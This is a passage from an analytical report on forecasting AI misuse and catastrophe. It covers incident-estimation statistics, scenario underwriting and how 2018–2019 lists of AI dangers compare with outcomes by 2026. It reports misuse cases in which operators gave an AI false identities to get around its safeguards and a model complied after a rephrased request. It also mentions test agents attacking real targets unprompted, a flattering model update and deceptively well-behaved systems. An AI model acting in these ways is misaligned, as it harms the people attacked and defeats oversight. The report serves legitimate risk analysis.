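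The 6% is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% probability, the estimate is off by no more than 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ *N*), where *N* is the number of observations. This limit is 3.6 percentage points for 20,000 incidents but 36 points for 200, so with 200 incidents the guarantee allows a true figure as high as 42%. The guarantee covers the worst case and typical errors are much smaller, but a small database can't support a confident claim that only 6% remains unseen.

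The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. If they split "fraud by email" into ten narrower types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though the incidents are the same. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new type would do, so most new types might be trivial while one might be worse than everything in the database.

All of this assumes that each incident is an independent draw from a source that stays the same. AI incidents break that assumption in several ways. A new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so new kinds of incident become possible. For example, we could learn little from incidents recorded before 2026 about how often a model would invent false identities to pressure a software maintainer, because earlier models may not have been able or inclined to do it. We could use only the incidents since the latest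 models came out, but then the database would be much smaller.

Attackers also copy one another. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when successive observations depend on each other, the estimate can stay wrong however much data people collect. If criminals use each new method five times in a row and then abandon it, 200 incidents will include 40 methods, none of which appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate will therefore be 0%, even though one incident in five introduced a new method.

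Finally, attackers learn from their attempts, as modern fuzzers do. A fuzzer favours inputs like those that have already produced interesting results, so its chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimates that correct for it. Researchers could study how a fuzzer adapts because people wrote it, but it is much harder to correct for a criminal who looks for a method that nobody has guarded against.

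So the estimate is a reasonable guide to how much a database has missed about the period it covers, but a poor one to what the next model will make possible. It doesn't work for catastrophes, because there aren't 200 past cases to count.

### Writing the missing events

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed "unknown threat models" among the limits of testing AI systems for danger. They wrote that it is "difficult to anticipate all the different plausible pathways to extreme risk", especially for highly capable models, which might find creative ways to reach their goals. They also warned that nobody can fully foresee how a model will behave once users find new applications for it or it interacts with other AI systems.

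Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, quote this passage and reply that anticipating every pathway is impossible, not just difficult. They propose to keep shortening the list of what people have missed. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that have been imagined but haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". An unimagined event can become an imagined one, and either can become an observed one, but not the reverse. If people just wait, they will eventually discover the unimagined events when they happen. Speculation is meant to identify them before then.

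The researchers want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. Their model is an exercise that American insurers already carry out. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that each year the resulting programme makes insurers work through attacks that have never happened.

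In one of these exercises, a car bomb goes off at 11 on a Tuesday morning at a named street corner in Atlanta. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137. A light wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east, and the text names the districts at the edges of the affected area. Each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened anywhere, but an insurer can make this estimate because it knows which buildings and employees it covers in the area.

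Carpenter and colleagues propose repeating this process. An agency (a government body, charity or insurance company) writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and gives it to a group of underwriters, the people at insurers who judge how likely a loss is and what to charge for covering it. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost, and they also track real incidents. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for total risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next one.

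A good story should include at least one step where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one of the researchers' examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. That story lets people suggest safeguards, such as watching for suspicious requests to the AI system, checking laboratories for the materials, or warning passengers. The underwriters can then price the story again with one of those safeguards added.

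### Why the writers and the underwriters should be different people

People who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing are poor judges of how likely it is. If the writers also set the probability, a frightening enough story could raise the estimated risk above the level at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. Carpenter and colleagues call such a story a red line event, and they expect such false alarms mostly in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset a bad one. Separate underwriters can accept that a story is coherent and still give it a frequency close to zero.

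The separation helps only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, and the psychology gives some reason to doubt that they will. In Istanbul in 1982, the professional analysts who gave the higher estimate to a diplomatic break caused by an invasion had read only one sentence of a story someone else wrote.

Detail also makes a scenario harder to price. The street corner and the wind direction help an insurer estimate its losses, but the chance of a bomb on exactly that corner at exactly that hour is almost zero. Underwriters who priced that exact scenario would add almost nothing to the total. To get a useful figure, they have to treat Atlanta as one example of a radioactive bomb in a large city and price the whole class, which means deciding how broad that class is. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't settled which details matter for judging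 frequency and loss.

### The estimate and what it is compared with

Carpenter and colleagues call the combined figure the process-knowable risk estimate. To calculate it, they multiply how often each kind of event happens by its average loss, then add up the results for observed and imagined events.

| Event | How often | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 5 in 10 years | $20 million | $10 million |
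| Imagined power grid failure | Once in 100 years | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Imagined air traffic failure | Once in 500 years | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Imagined engineered disease | Once in 10,000 years | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Total | | | $50 million |

An analyst who relies only on history estimates losses of $10 million. In the model, though, she notices some of the imagined risk without any organised effort. If she notices a quarter of it, her estimate rises to $20 million, still $30 million below the full estimate. She also underestimates how much losses would vary from year to year if the imagined events were real possibilities, because she has left out most of the rare and enormous ones. The researchers find that speculation helps most at the beginning, and when people who don't speculate would be slow to notice the dangers.

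These results are weaker than they seem, because the model measures the historical analyst's error against the speculative estimate rather than the true risk, so her estimate is bound to come out too low. Suppose the underwriters have overestimated the frequency of all three imagined disasters by a factor of four. Leaving aside disasters nobody has imagined, the true figure is then $20 million. The historical analyst is exactly right, and the elaborate process gives a figure two and a half times too high. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but in that part of the model they assume that the errors average out to zero.

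So the mathematics describes what follows if the underwriters are roughly right, but it can't show that they are. Nobody has tested the whole process on AI, and the researchers say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The model assumes that people record every imagined event in full and never forget it, which may not hold in practice. Before the September 11 attacks, officials had imagined a suicide hijacking more than once, but the idea had no effect on what they did. Publishing every story would help people remember it, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that criminals could learn from the stories, and that an AI system with harmful aims might choose whatever its overseers had not imagined. They suggest keeping some stories private, which would make those stories harder for others to check or build on.

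The model also depends on underwriters being able to price what they read about. The Atlanta exercise supports only half of this assumption, because it mainly involves estimating losses and hardly involves probabilities. Losses are easier to estimate than probabilities when the cause is a bomb, because engineers understand its effects. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what an AI system outside human control would damage.

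Insurers themselves seem unsure. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policies that exclude AI. It says insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of losses that all pricing requires, and recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful, arguing that the industry could provide billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if it works together, but it discusses catastrophes such as loss of control separately. Underwriters will probably get good at pricing the mistakes of AI assistants well before they can price the disasters that *Dark Speculation* is about.

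Another assumption is that catastrophes arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks, and that damage to power grids and transport would also hurt financial markets. They believe speculation would still be worthwhile, though the model would be more complicated. That seems right for finding dangers, but three disasters that tend to happen together are much worse for an insurer or a government than three that don't, even if the expected yearly loss is the same.

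### Whether more stories mean less ignorance

The basic calculation adds a risk estimate for each new scenario and never subtracts anything. If two scenarios describe the same danger in different cities, the total counts it twice unless somebody notices the overlap. The estimated risk could therefore keep rising just because people write more scenarios. Breaking a danger into more specific cases similarly raises people's intuitive estimates of the risk, even when nobody adds up any numbers.

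A new story reduces ignorance if it does more than add to the total. It might reveal a step that no earlier story contained, or show that an existing safeguard would fail. The stopping rule in *Dark Speculation* is to continue only while the next round should be worth more than it costs, counting better estimates and new safeguards as benefits. Stories about similar attacks will probably bring less and less benefit, but if technology keeps producing new kinds of danger, the condition for stopping may never be met.

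One could also apply the Good–Turing method to the stories. Suppose several teams that haven't spoken to each other write 200 scenarios between them, and 60 types of danger appear only once. The chance that the next scenario describes a new type is then about 30%, so it is too early to stop. If only 2 types appeared once, the teams would have nearly exhausted what people like them can imagine. They could still be missing real dangers, because they might all share the same blind spot. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams and outside audits for this reason.

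Steele and Stefánsson suggest a more practical test. They see scenario planning as a way to overcome limited awareness, and think it should aim to reach the point where further discoveries only fill in details without changing which option looks best. Climate researchers, for example, have built emissions scenarios by combining extreme values for population growth and technological change. The researchers can't list every possible future, but they can hope that most fall between the extremes. The method fails if the future depends on something they left out.

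This is also a reason to write scenarios that nobody expects to come true. The think tank CFG chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking, and uses them to see which policies hold up across very different futures. This doesn't require assigning a probability to each scenario. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives another reason to compare several scenarios: a measure that helps in one may do harm in another. For example, restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies might stop a terrorist, but it would also give more power to a government that wanted to misuse them.

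People who think AI is unpredictable therefore have more reason to write scenarios than people who think they already know the dangers. Yasseri's junction full of German and Italian cars is a small scenario that he uses to make readers aware of something they may not have considered. The EU applies the same idea when it requires developers to look for risks beyond the listed ones and then write scenarios for them.

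Writing scenarios can also make people overconfident. Carpenter and colleagues note that an analyst who knows she has speculated carefully may underestimate what remains unimagined, while someone who has never tried may assume that it is very large. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such underestimates are likely, since people tended to treat the list in front of them as nearly complete. The combined estimate makes the mistake easier because it has no entry for events that nobody has imagined. Anyone who publishes the estimate should add one, even if they can't put a number on it.

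## What past lists of AI dangers caught and missed

Writing scenarios is worthwhile only if some resemble what later happens. Two lists of AI dangers are now old enough to check. Brundage and colleagues published theirs in February 2018, and a workshop at University College London (UCL) ranked possible AI crimes a year later.

### Two lists from 2018 and 2019

Brundage and colleagues described 19 malicious uses of AI in a sentence or two each: eight digital, five physical and six political. They added four short stories, including the one about SweepBot. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, said in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* that they had imagined the next five to ten years. Most of that time has now passed.

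The UCL workshop had 31 delegates, with 14 from universities, 10 from police, defence and other government bodies, and 7 from companies. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news and fiction, and the delegates could add their own. In small groups, the delegates rated each crime on its potential harm, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. For each criterion, a group arranged the crimes on a grid with only one space at each end and most spaces near the middle. The ratings therefore compare crimes with each other and don't estimate how often any would happen.

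The organisers averaged the ratings and gave each crime an overall score:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit).

Suppose a crime scores 1 for achievability, 0.5 for difficulty of defeat, −0.5 for harm and 0.2 for profit, where 0 is average. The first two scores add up to 1.5 and the last two to −0.3. The crime's severity is the lower sum, −0.3. A crime therefore ranks low if it is easy but trivial, or if it would be terrible but seems out of reach.

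The delegates ranked impersonation by fake audio or video first. The other five crimes in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The lowest group included AI-assisted stalking, fake reviews and small robots that climb through letterboxes to help burglars. Forged art and music came last. The delegates were looking up to 15 years ahead, to about 2034.

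The table grades the main items on both lists. The grades are this report's own judgements, not a published review's findings, and another reader might grade some items differently. "At scale" means that many separate groups have done what the item describes or that it has affected thousands of people. "Isolated cases" means a few documented examples, and "not seen" means no well-documented one.

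| Danger | 2018 list | 2019 ranking | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by fake voice or video | Yes | Highest | At scale |
| Personalised phishing | Yes | High | At scale |
| Large-scale blackmail | No | High | At scale, mostly with sexual images |
| AI-written fake news | Yes | High | At scale, with little sign of effect |
| Hacking run largely by AI | Yes | Medium | At scale |
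| State surveillance of dissidents | Yes | Not ranked | At scale |
| Criminal use of software flaws found by AI | Yes | Not ranked separately | Isolated cases |
| Disinformation tailored to voting districts | Yes | Not ranked separately | Isolated cases |
| Drones that strike without a human pilot | Yes | Medium | Isolated cases |
| One person launching a large drone swarm | Yes | Medium | Not seen |
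| Driverless vehicles used as weapons | Yes | High | Not seen |
| Wide disruption from an attack on AI-controlled systems | In part | High | Not seen |

The six dangers that arrived at scale involve messages, images, data and code, while the three that nobody has seen would do their damage in the physical world. Both groups of forecasters partly expected this. Brundage and colleagues wrote that much of robotics had not changed as dramatically as other areas of AI, and the workshop's organisers thought AI was better suited to bank fraud than to pub brawls.

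### Fake voices and faces

The best official figures on impersonation come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints about internet crime. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, and the victims lost $893 million.

The UCL delegates imagined a criminal who poses as someone's child in a video call to get money from elderly parents. Victims reported losing over $5 million to similar "distress" scams, in which a criminal clones a relative's voice to fake an emergency, but that is less than 1% of all reported AI-related losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations with victims at once, or to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive seems to recommend the investment. Companies lost another $30 million to AI-assisted business email compromise, in only 135 complaints.

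British figures are smaller but follow the same pattern. The City of London Police received 956 fraud reports that mentioned AI in the year to spring 2026, up from 193 the year before, and reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the most common type. Some victims believed criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks, which resembles another of the workshop's examples.

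All these numbers depend on victims noticing the AI. The FBI says investment scams of every kind cost over $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap between this total and the losses reported as involving AI could also mean that most swindlers still don't use it. Part of the British increase may come from people suspecting fakes more often.

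Easier impersonation hasn't increased every kind of impersonation fraud either. Cases in which criminals posed as a bank, the police or another organisation fell by 11% in 2025, according to figures from the banking body UK Finance in a BBC report reposted by Hiru News.

Extortion accounted for 1,764 of the AI-related complaints to the FBI, more than any other type of crime except investment fraud, but the average loss was about $1,700. The Irish Examiner's *Interpol* reports that the international police organisation has seen a "global surge" in AI-enhanced schemes such as sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images of the victim. The workshop's organisers knew of a cruder version, in which the blackmailer only pretends to have a video, but AI can now produce one.

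### Hacking by AI agents

The workshop gave AI-run hacking a middling rank. Delegates thought it would be harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could do it. Because the formula takes the smaller sum, that doubt lowered the crime's rank. The judgement was fair in 2019, but it made the ranking depend on what AI could do that year.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was an early sign of the change. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical firms and government bodies. The operators broke the attack into small tasks and gave the AI false identities to get around its safeguards.

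Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, was working in a similar way. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. In a criminal case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

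Other assessments were more cautious. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion in early 2026 that "autonomous attacks remain limited". Within months, models tested by the UK AI Security Institute completed long attacks on simulated networks by themselves, which made part of that conclusion outdated. In real attacks, people still choose the targets. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google had not yet seen an AI system exploit previously unknown flaws in live targets entirely on its own.

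Crime statistics include hardly any AI-run hacking. The FBI received only 16 AI-related complaints about ransomware in 2025, with no reported losses, and 42 about other malicious software. A company that finds its files gone usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent took them, whereas a victim can often tell that a video was fake. AI developers can tell, but each sees only how its own models are used, and Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. These sources show that AI-run hacking has spread, but not what share of all hacking it makes up.

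### Cars and drones

Driverless vehicles probably ranked high largely because of recent news. Terrorists had driven vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017, and it is easy to imagine software replacing the driver. The organisers admitted that current events had shaped the discussion. However, a terrorist would have to override the car's safety systems to do what any willing driver can already do, and the delegates expected ordinary barriers to stop such attacks.

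Drones are harder to grade because the answer depends on what counts as AI. Small armed drones have become one of the main weapons in Ukraine, but human pilots steer most of them, and drones that strike independently are not yet in wide use. The 2018 list could get full credit for drones under a loose definition of AI, but less under a strict one, because it predicted autonomous attacks.

Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would let unskilled people carry out physical attacks that require expertise, such as long-range shooting with a rifle that aims itself. The prediction came true in hacking instead, where unskilled attackers gained the most from AI.

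### Surveillance and propaganda

The 2018 list by Brundage and colleagues did well on surveillance, though it deserves only partial credit because they said some of the uses on it were already happening in a limited form. Anthropic found that a consultant had used its models to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. An organisation linked to Iran's security agencies claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. The UCL delegates ranked AI-assisted stalking low because they thought it could not operate at scale, which is true for an individual stalker, but governments can monitor people at scale.

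Predictions of AI propaganda came true, but as far as anyone can measure, the propaganda has not done the harm people feared. One man in Bangladesh used AI to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented news stories. A platform run from Istanbul profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts, which closely matches the 2018 prediction about personalised messages in swing districts. But Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian campaign had reached real communities. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly concludes that AI has not given influence campaigns any breakthrough. This is weak evidence that the campaigns fail, because developers can count the articles a model writes much more easily than they can measure whether those articles change people's minds.

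### How the four stories turned out

None of the four stories in the 2018 report came true as written, but three have a recognisable counterpart.

In one scenario, an AI system studies a security manager called Jackie online, learns that she likes model trains, and targets her with an advertisement for a train set. When she opens the brochure, hidden software steals her password. Google describes an attacker who asked an AI model for the exact make and model of a target's computer and for photographs of the person using it.

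In another story, criminals keep supplying a ransomware program called WannaLaugh with new software flaws found by AI, and it infects hundreds of millions of devices. In 2026 Google found criminals planning to attack large numbers of systems through a flaw that Google believes they discovered with AI. Google's warning to the software's maker may have stopped the attack.

In the third, police come for Avinash before he can hold his protest. Anthropic describes a user, apparently a Chinese police academy student, who got its model to name 10 private citizens for "control", which included intercepting them before they could petition the authorities. The model initially refused but complied when the user rephrased the request.

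SweepBot has no counterpart. It is also the only one of the four stories in which a robot carries out the attack.

### Harms that the lists left out

Some of the AI harms that people now worry about most are on neither list. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. In 2026, AI agents being tested attacked real people and organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

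Both lists were about people who mean harm, and nobody in these cases did, so it would be unfair to call these failures of foresight. Brundage and colleagues also pointed readers to separate research, some of it from 2016, on AI systems that cause harm their designers didn't intend. But it would be a mistake to treat a list of misuses as a list of everything that could go wrong. A government prepared for all 19 descriptions would still have had no plan for a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal teenager.

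The 2018 list also had gaps within its own subject. None of its 19 descriptions mentions fake sexual images. The FBI has since linked 214 of its AI-related complaints in 2025 to crimes against children, and Interpol says sextortion now affects minors. The UCL organisers noticed that their delegates tended to give low ratings to crimes that severely harm one person at a time. Those ratings make sense if each crime stays rare, but not if the same tool lets thousands of people commit it.

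The biggest omission from the stories may be a general-purpose assistant that anybody can rent from a company by the month and use to profile a victim, write the malicious software and translate the threats. In the story about Jackie, an AI system identifies her weakness, but a human freelancer writes the malicious software. Criminals now also steal access to such assistants. Anthropic describes a gang that took a victim's AI account key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A company that rents out its model can also watch for misuse and ban accounts, which wouldn't work if every criminal built his own AI.

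### What incident databases can count

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, but counting the entries doesn't show what proportion of all AI harm the past lists of AI dangers covered.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news articles and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), covers two years of attacks around the world because a single article about a Google report described them all. A single car crash that made the news could also be one entry. If the database held only those two entries, hacking and car crashes would each make up half of the recorded incidents.

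The summaries can also exaggerate. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) says that scammers' use of AI led to $14 billion in cryptocurrency losses, but its next sentence says only that the research company Chainalysis called AI tactics a major driver of the increase. AI-related losses of all kinds reported to the FBI in 2025 came to about a sixteenth of that sum. The two figures cover different places and victims, but the larger one probably far overstates the losses caused by AI.

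Journalists tend to report harms that are new, visible and easy to blame on AI, such as a fake video of a celebrity. They may never report on a lonely person whose chatbot slowly makes things worse, or a company that doesn't know an AI agent robbed it. The share of each harm in a database of news reports therefore reflects what journalists noticed more than what AI did. Complaints to the FBI include many cases too ordinary for the news, but only harms that victims see as internet crime.

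### Forecasts of how fast AI would improve

Both lists mostly omit when each danger would arrive. Other people made dated forecasts, and those on AI were too cautious. In 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in those fields and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers to the first 38 questions with what happened.

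| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

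A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, and these four results are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, all four become likely, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. But the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology, since they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually removed.

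Forecasts about AI have been more accurate over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests it reports. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People had foreseen the danger of AI hacking by 2018, but seven years later they still underestimated how quickly AI was improving at it.

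The people who were right about AI progress disagree about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. The results are a reason to expect AI to improve faster than many experts say, but not to trust either the optimists or the pessimists about the consequences.

### Good foresight or easy categories

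One could read the record as a success for scenario writers. They were right about most of the categories of danger and wrong about the details, as they had said they would be when they called their scenarios illustrations. A sceptic would reply that predictions about such broad categories could hardly fail. For example, "Criminals will use AI to deceive people" was a safe prediction in 2018, because a single convincing fake invoice would have made it true.

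The sceptic is right about several items, since phishing, propaganda and state surveillance all existed before 2018 and people who do such things usually adopt new tools. But the predictions could fail, because most of the physical ones did not come true. The workshop also ranked about 20 crimes, and the one it put first now costs people hundreds of millions of dollars a year. However, two of its six highest-ranked crimes have not happened, and AI-run hacking, which it ranked in the middle, has become one of the most serious.

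The 2018 report did best when it explained how AI would change crime, which was more specific than naming categories of danger but more general than telling stories. Two of its predictions about this were better preparation for 2026 than all four of its stories. Brundage and colleagues noted that attackers had always had to choose between a few carefully researched attacks and many crude ones, and predicted that AI would weaken this trade-off. They could have been wrong, for example if AI-written messages had been easy to produce but unconvincing. The second prediction was that attacks would become harder to trace to the people responsible. Anthropic's investigators now say that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because individuals can do what once took a state.

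Any scorecard like this one is also unfair to warnings that worked. If Google did stop the criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw they had found with AI, counting only completed attacks would make that warning look like a false alarm. But anyone whose prediction failed can say that the warning prevented the attack. This excuse is believable when there is evidence of an attempt, such as the criminals' code in Google's case. Nobody has produced similar evidence for driverless cars, so terrorists probably never found them worth the effort.

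## Protection that does not depend on guessing the scenario, and how to divide effort

A city that had prepared only for terrorists in driverless cars would have prepared for an attack that has not happened so far. A concrete barrier, by contrast, stops a car whether or not anyone is driving it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues that societies should rely less on guessing correctly.

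### Anticipation and resilience

Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage. Resilience is the ability to absorb a harm, recover and learn from it, whether or not anyone foresaw it. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that resilience is usually the better strategy, though he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind." A general measure is not always a form of resilience. The barrier, for example, is anticipation because it prevents a crash, while spare hospital beds are resilience.

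Wildavsky gave an early version of the argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have met that demand, he wrote, and people who make no errors learn nothing. Possible dangers are also endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tries to guard against every possible danger uses up the money and skill it will need to deal with any it missed.

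His alternative was to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous possibilities and to keep a variety of energy sources, so that trouble with one would not stop the rest. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. Even in 1979 he was arguing for a balance, because he warned that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond.

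According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Invoice fraud meets both conditions, because a firm can expect false invoices and knows that phoning the supplier will expose most of them. If only one condition holds, Wildavsky still leans towards resilience, because a badly chosen precaution may do more harm than good. For example, researchers can predict that AI will get better at hacking, but nobody knows how to secure every old computer in every hospital. On Wildavsky's view, hospitals should put more of their effort into backups and practising how to work without computers.

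Short, a sociologist, raises several objections. Trial and error is unfair if some people gain from the trials and others suffer from the errors. Wildavsky also gives experience too much credit for modern safety, since public health improved partly because governments monitored disease, which is a form of anticipation. And backups help only if they don't fail together. Suppose a hospital has two computer systems that each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if both run on the same AI model, and a flaw in it causes half of each system's failures, they fail together on about one day in 200.

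Martin Katzman's review *Searching for Safety* (Cato Institute, 1988) pointed out that good risk managers already use both anticipation and a general ability to respond. He recommended anticipation for familiar technology that can't cause a catastrophe. For unfamiliar technology, he thought money might be better spent on the ability to respond. His advice works well for most AI fraud and most software faults, but it is less helpful for a technology that is both unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic, which is how many people see advanced AI.

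### Surviving the first failure

People can learn from an error only if they survive it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Such a risk leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee new kinds of threat and make sacrifices to prevent them. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, arguing that if we get superhuman intelligence wrong on the first try, we won't be alive to learn from the mistake.

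Wildavsky had already accepted the principle in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), written with Weiner. They considered a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The two sides therefore disagree more about whether AI is an unrecoverable danger than about what to do if it is.

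Bostrom's solution depends on foresight where foresight is least reliable. His list of ways humanity might end includes "something unforeseen", and nobody can take a specific precaution against that. Neither foresight nor learning from mistakes works directly against a danger that is both unforeseen and unrecoverable.

People can still limit how much damage any single failure does. Suppose a firm allows its AI assistant to pay out no more than $5,000 a day without a manager's approval. The limit caps the firm's daily loss whether the assistant misreads a message, acts on a fraudster's false claims or pursues some aim of its own. The firm doesn't need to know which of these will happen, but it does need to know that the assistant can pay out money. The limit would fail if the assistant could change it.

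Small failures can also be evidence of the risk of larger ones. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a species-destroying one. The July 2026 incident, in which an AI agent under test attacked a real software project, may be useful in the same way. But small AI failures help only if large ones resemble them, and a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would produce no small failures first.

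### General measures and the scenarios they still need

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI ability, the ability becomes available to others, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. People can intervene before any of these stages. The general measures below mostly differ in where on this path they act, and each needs some idea of what could go wrong.

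Staged release limits availability by giving a new model to a small group first and widening access after the developer has watched what happens. The first group can find faults that nobody predicted. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that it harms anybody in a trial with 1,000 users. With 50,000 users the chance is over 99%, and about five people would be harmed. Releasing the same model to 100 million people at once would harm about 10,000.

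Staged release begins with small trials, which miss rare harms, and the developer still needs to decide whom to admit first and what to watch for. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before others had such a model. That plan was based on a specific hacking scenario. Staged release also offers little protection against a model that causes harm inside the company that built it, and a release can't be reversed once people have downloaded the model.

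Incident reporting is useful at every stage because companies and users can report harms and near misses that nobody predicted, although it cannot protect the first victims. If an incident is defined by a closed list of catastrophes, like the one in California's SB 53, companies may not report a new kind of harm. People must also notice that AI was involved. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's role in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace, far more so than cigarettes' role in disease. A reporting form should therefore accept harms whose cause is unknown, and somebody has to look for patterns among them.

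Societal adaptation covers the last three stages, after an ability has become widely available. Bernardi and colleagues think it will matter more over time because training gets cheaper. They report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can't realistically supervise every small developer who could afford such a model.

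The researchers divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance could include making employees' names and contact details harder to find. Defence could include training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few of them see sensitive files. Remedy could include keeping false documents on the company's servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't trust them.

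Adaptation still depends partly on scenarios, because planning it "begins with a threat model", as Bernardi and colleagues say. How specific that model has to be depends on the stage. To avoid an attack, a planner needs to know something about the attacker, and to defend against one, she needs to know how it would get in. For some remedies, she needs to know only what might stop working. A hospital generator is useful whether the power fails because of a cyberattack by terrorists, a fault in an AI system or a storm. Remedies are therefore usually the most general kind of protection, but they come too late to help the first people harmed, and they are useless if nobody can repair the damage.

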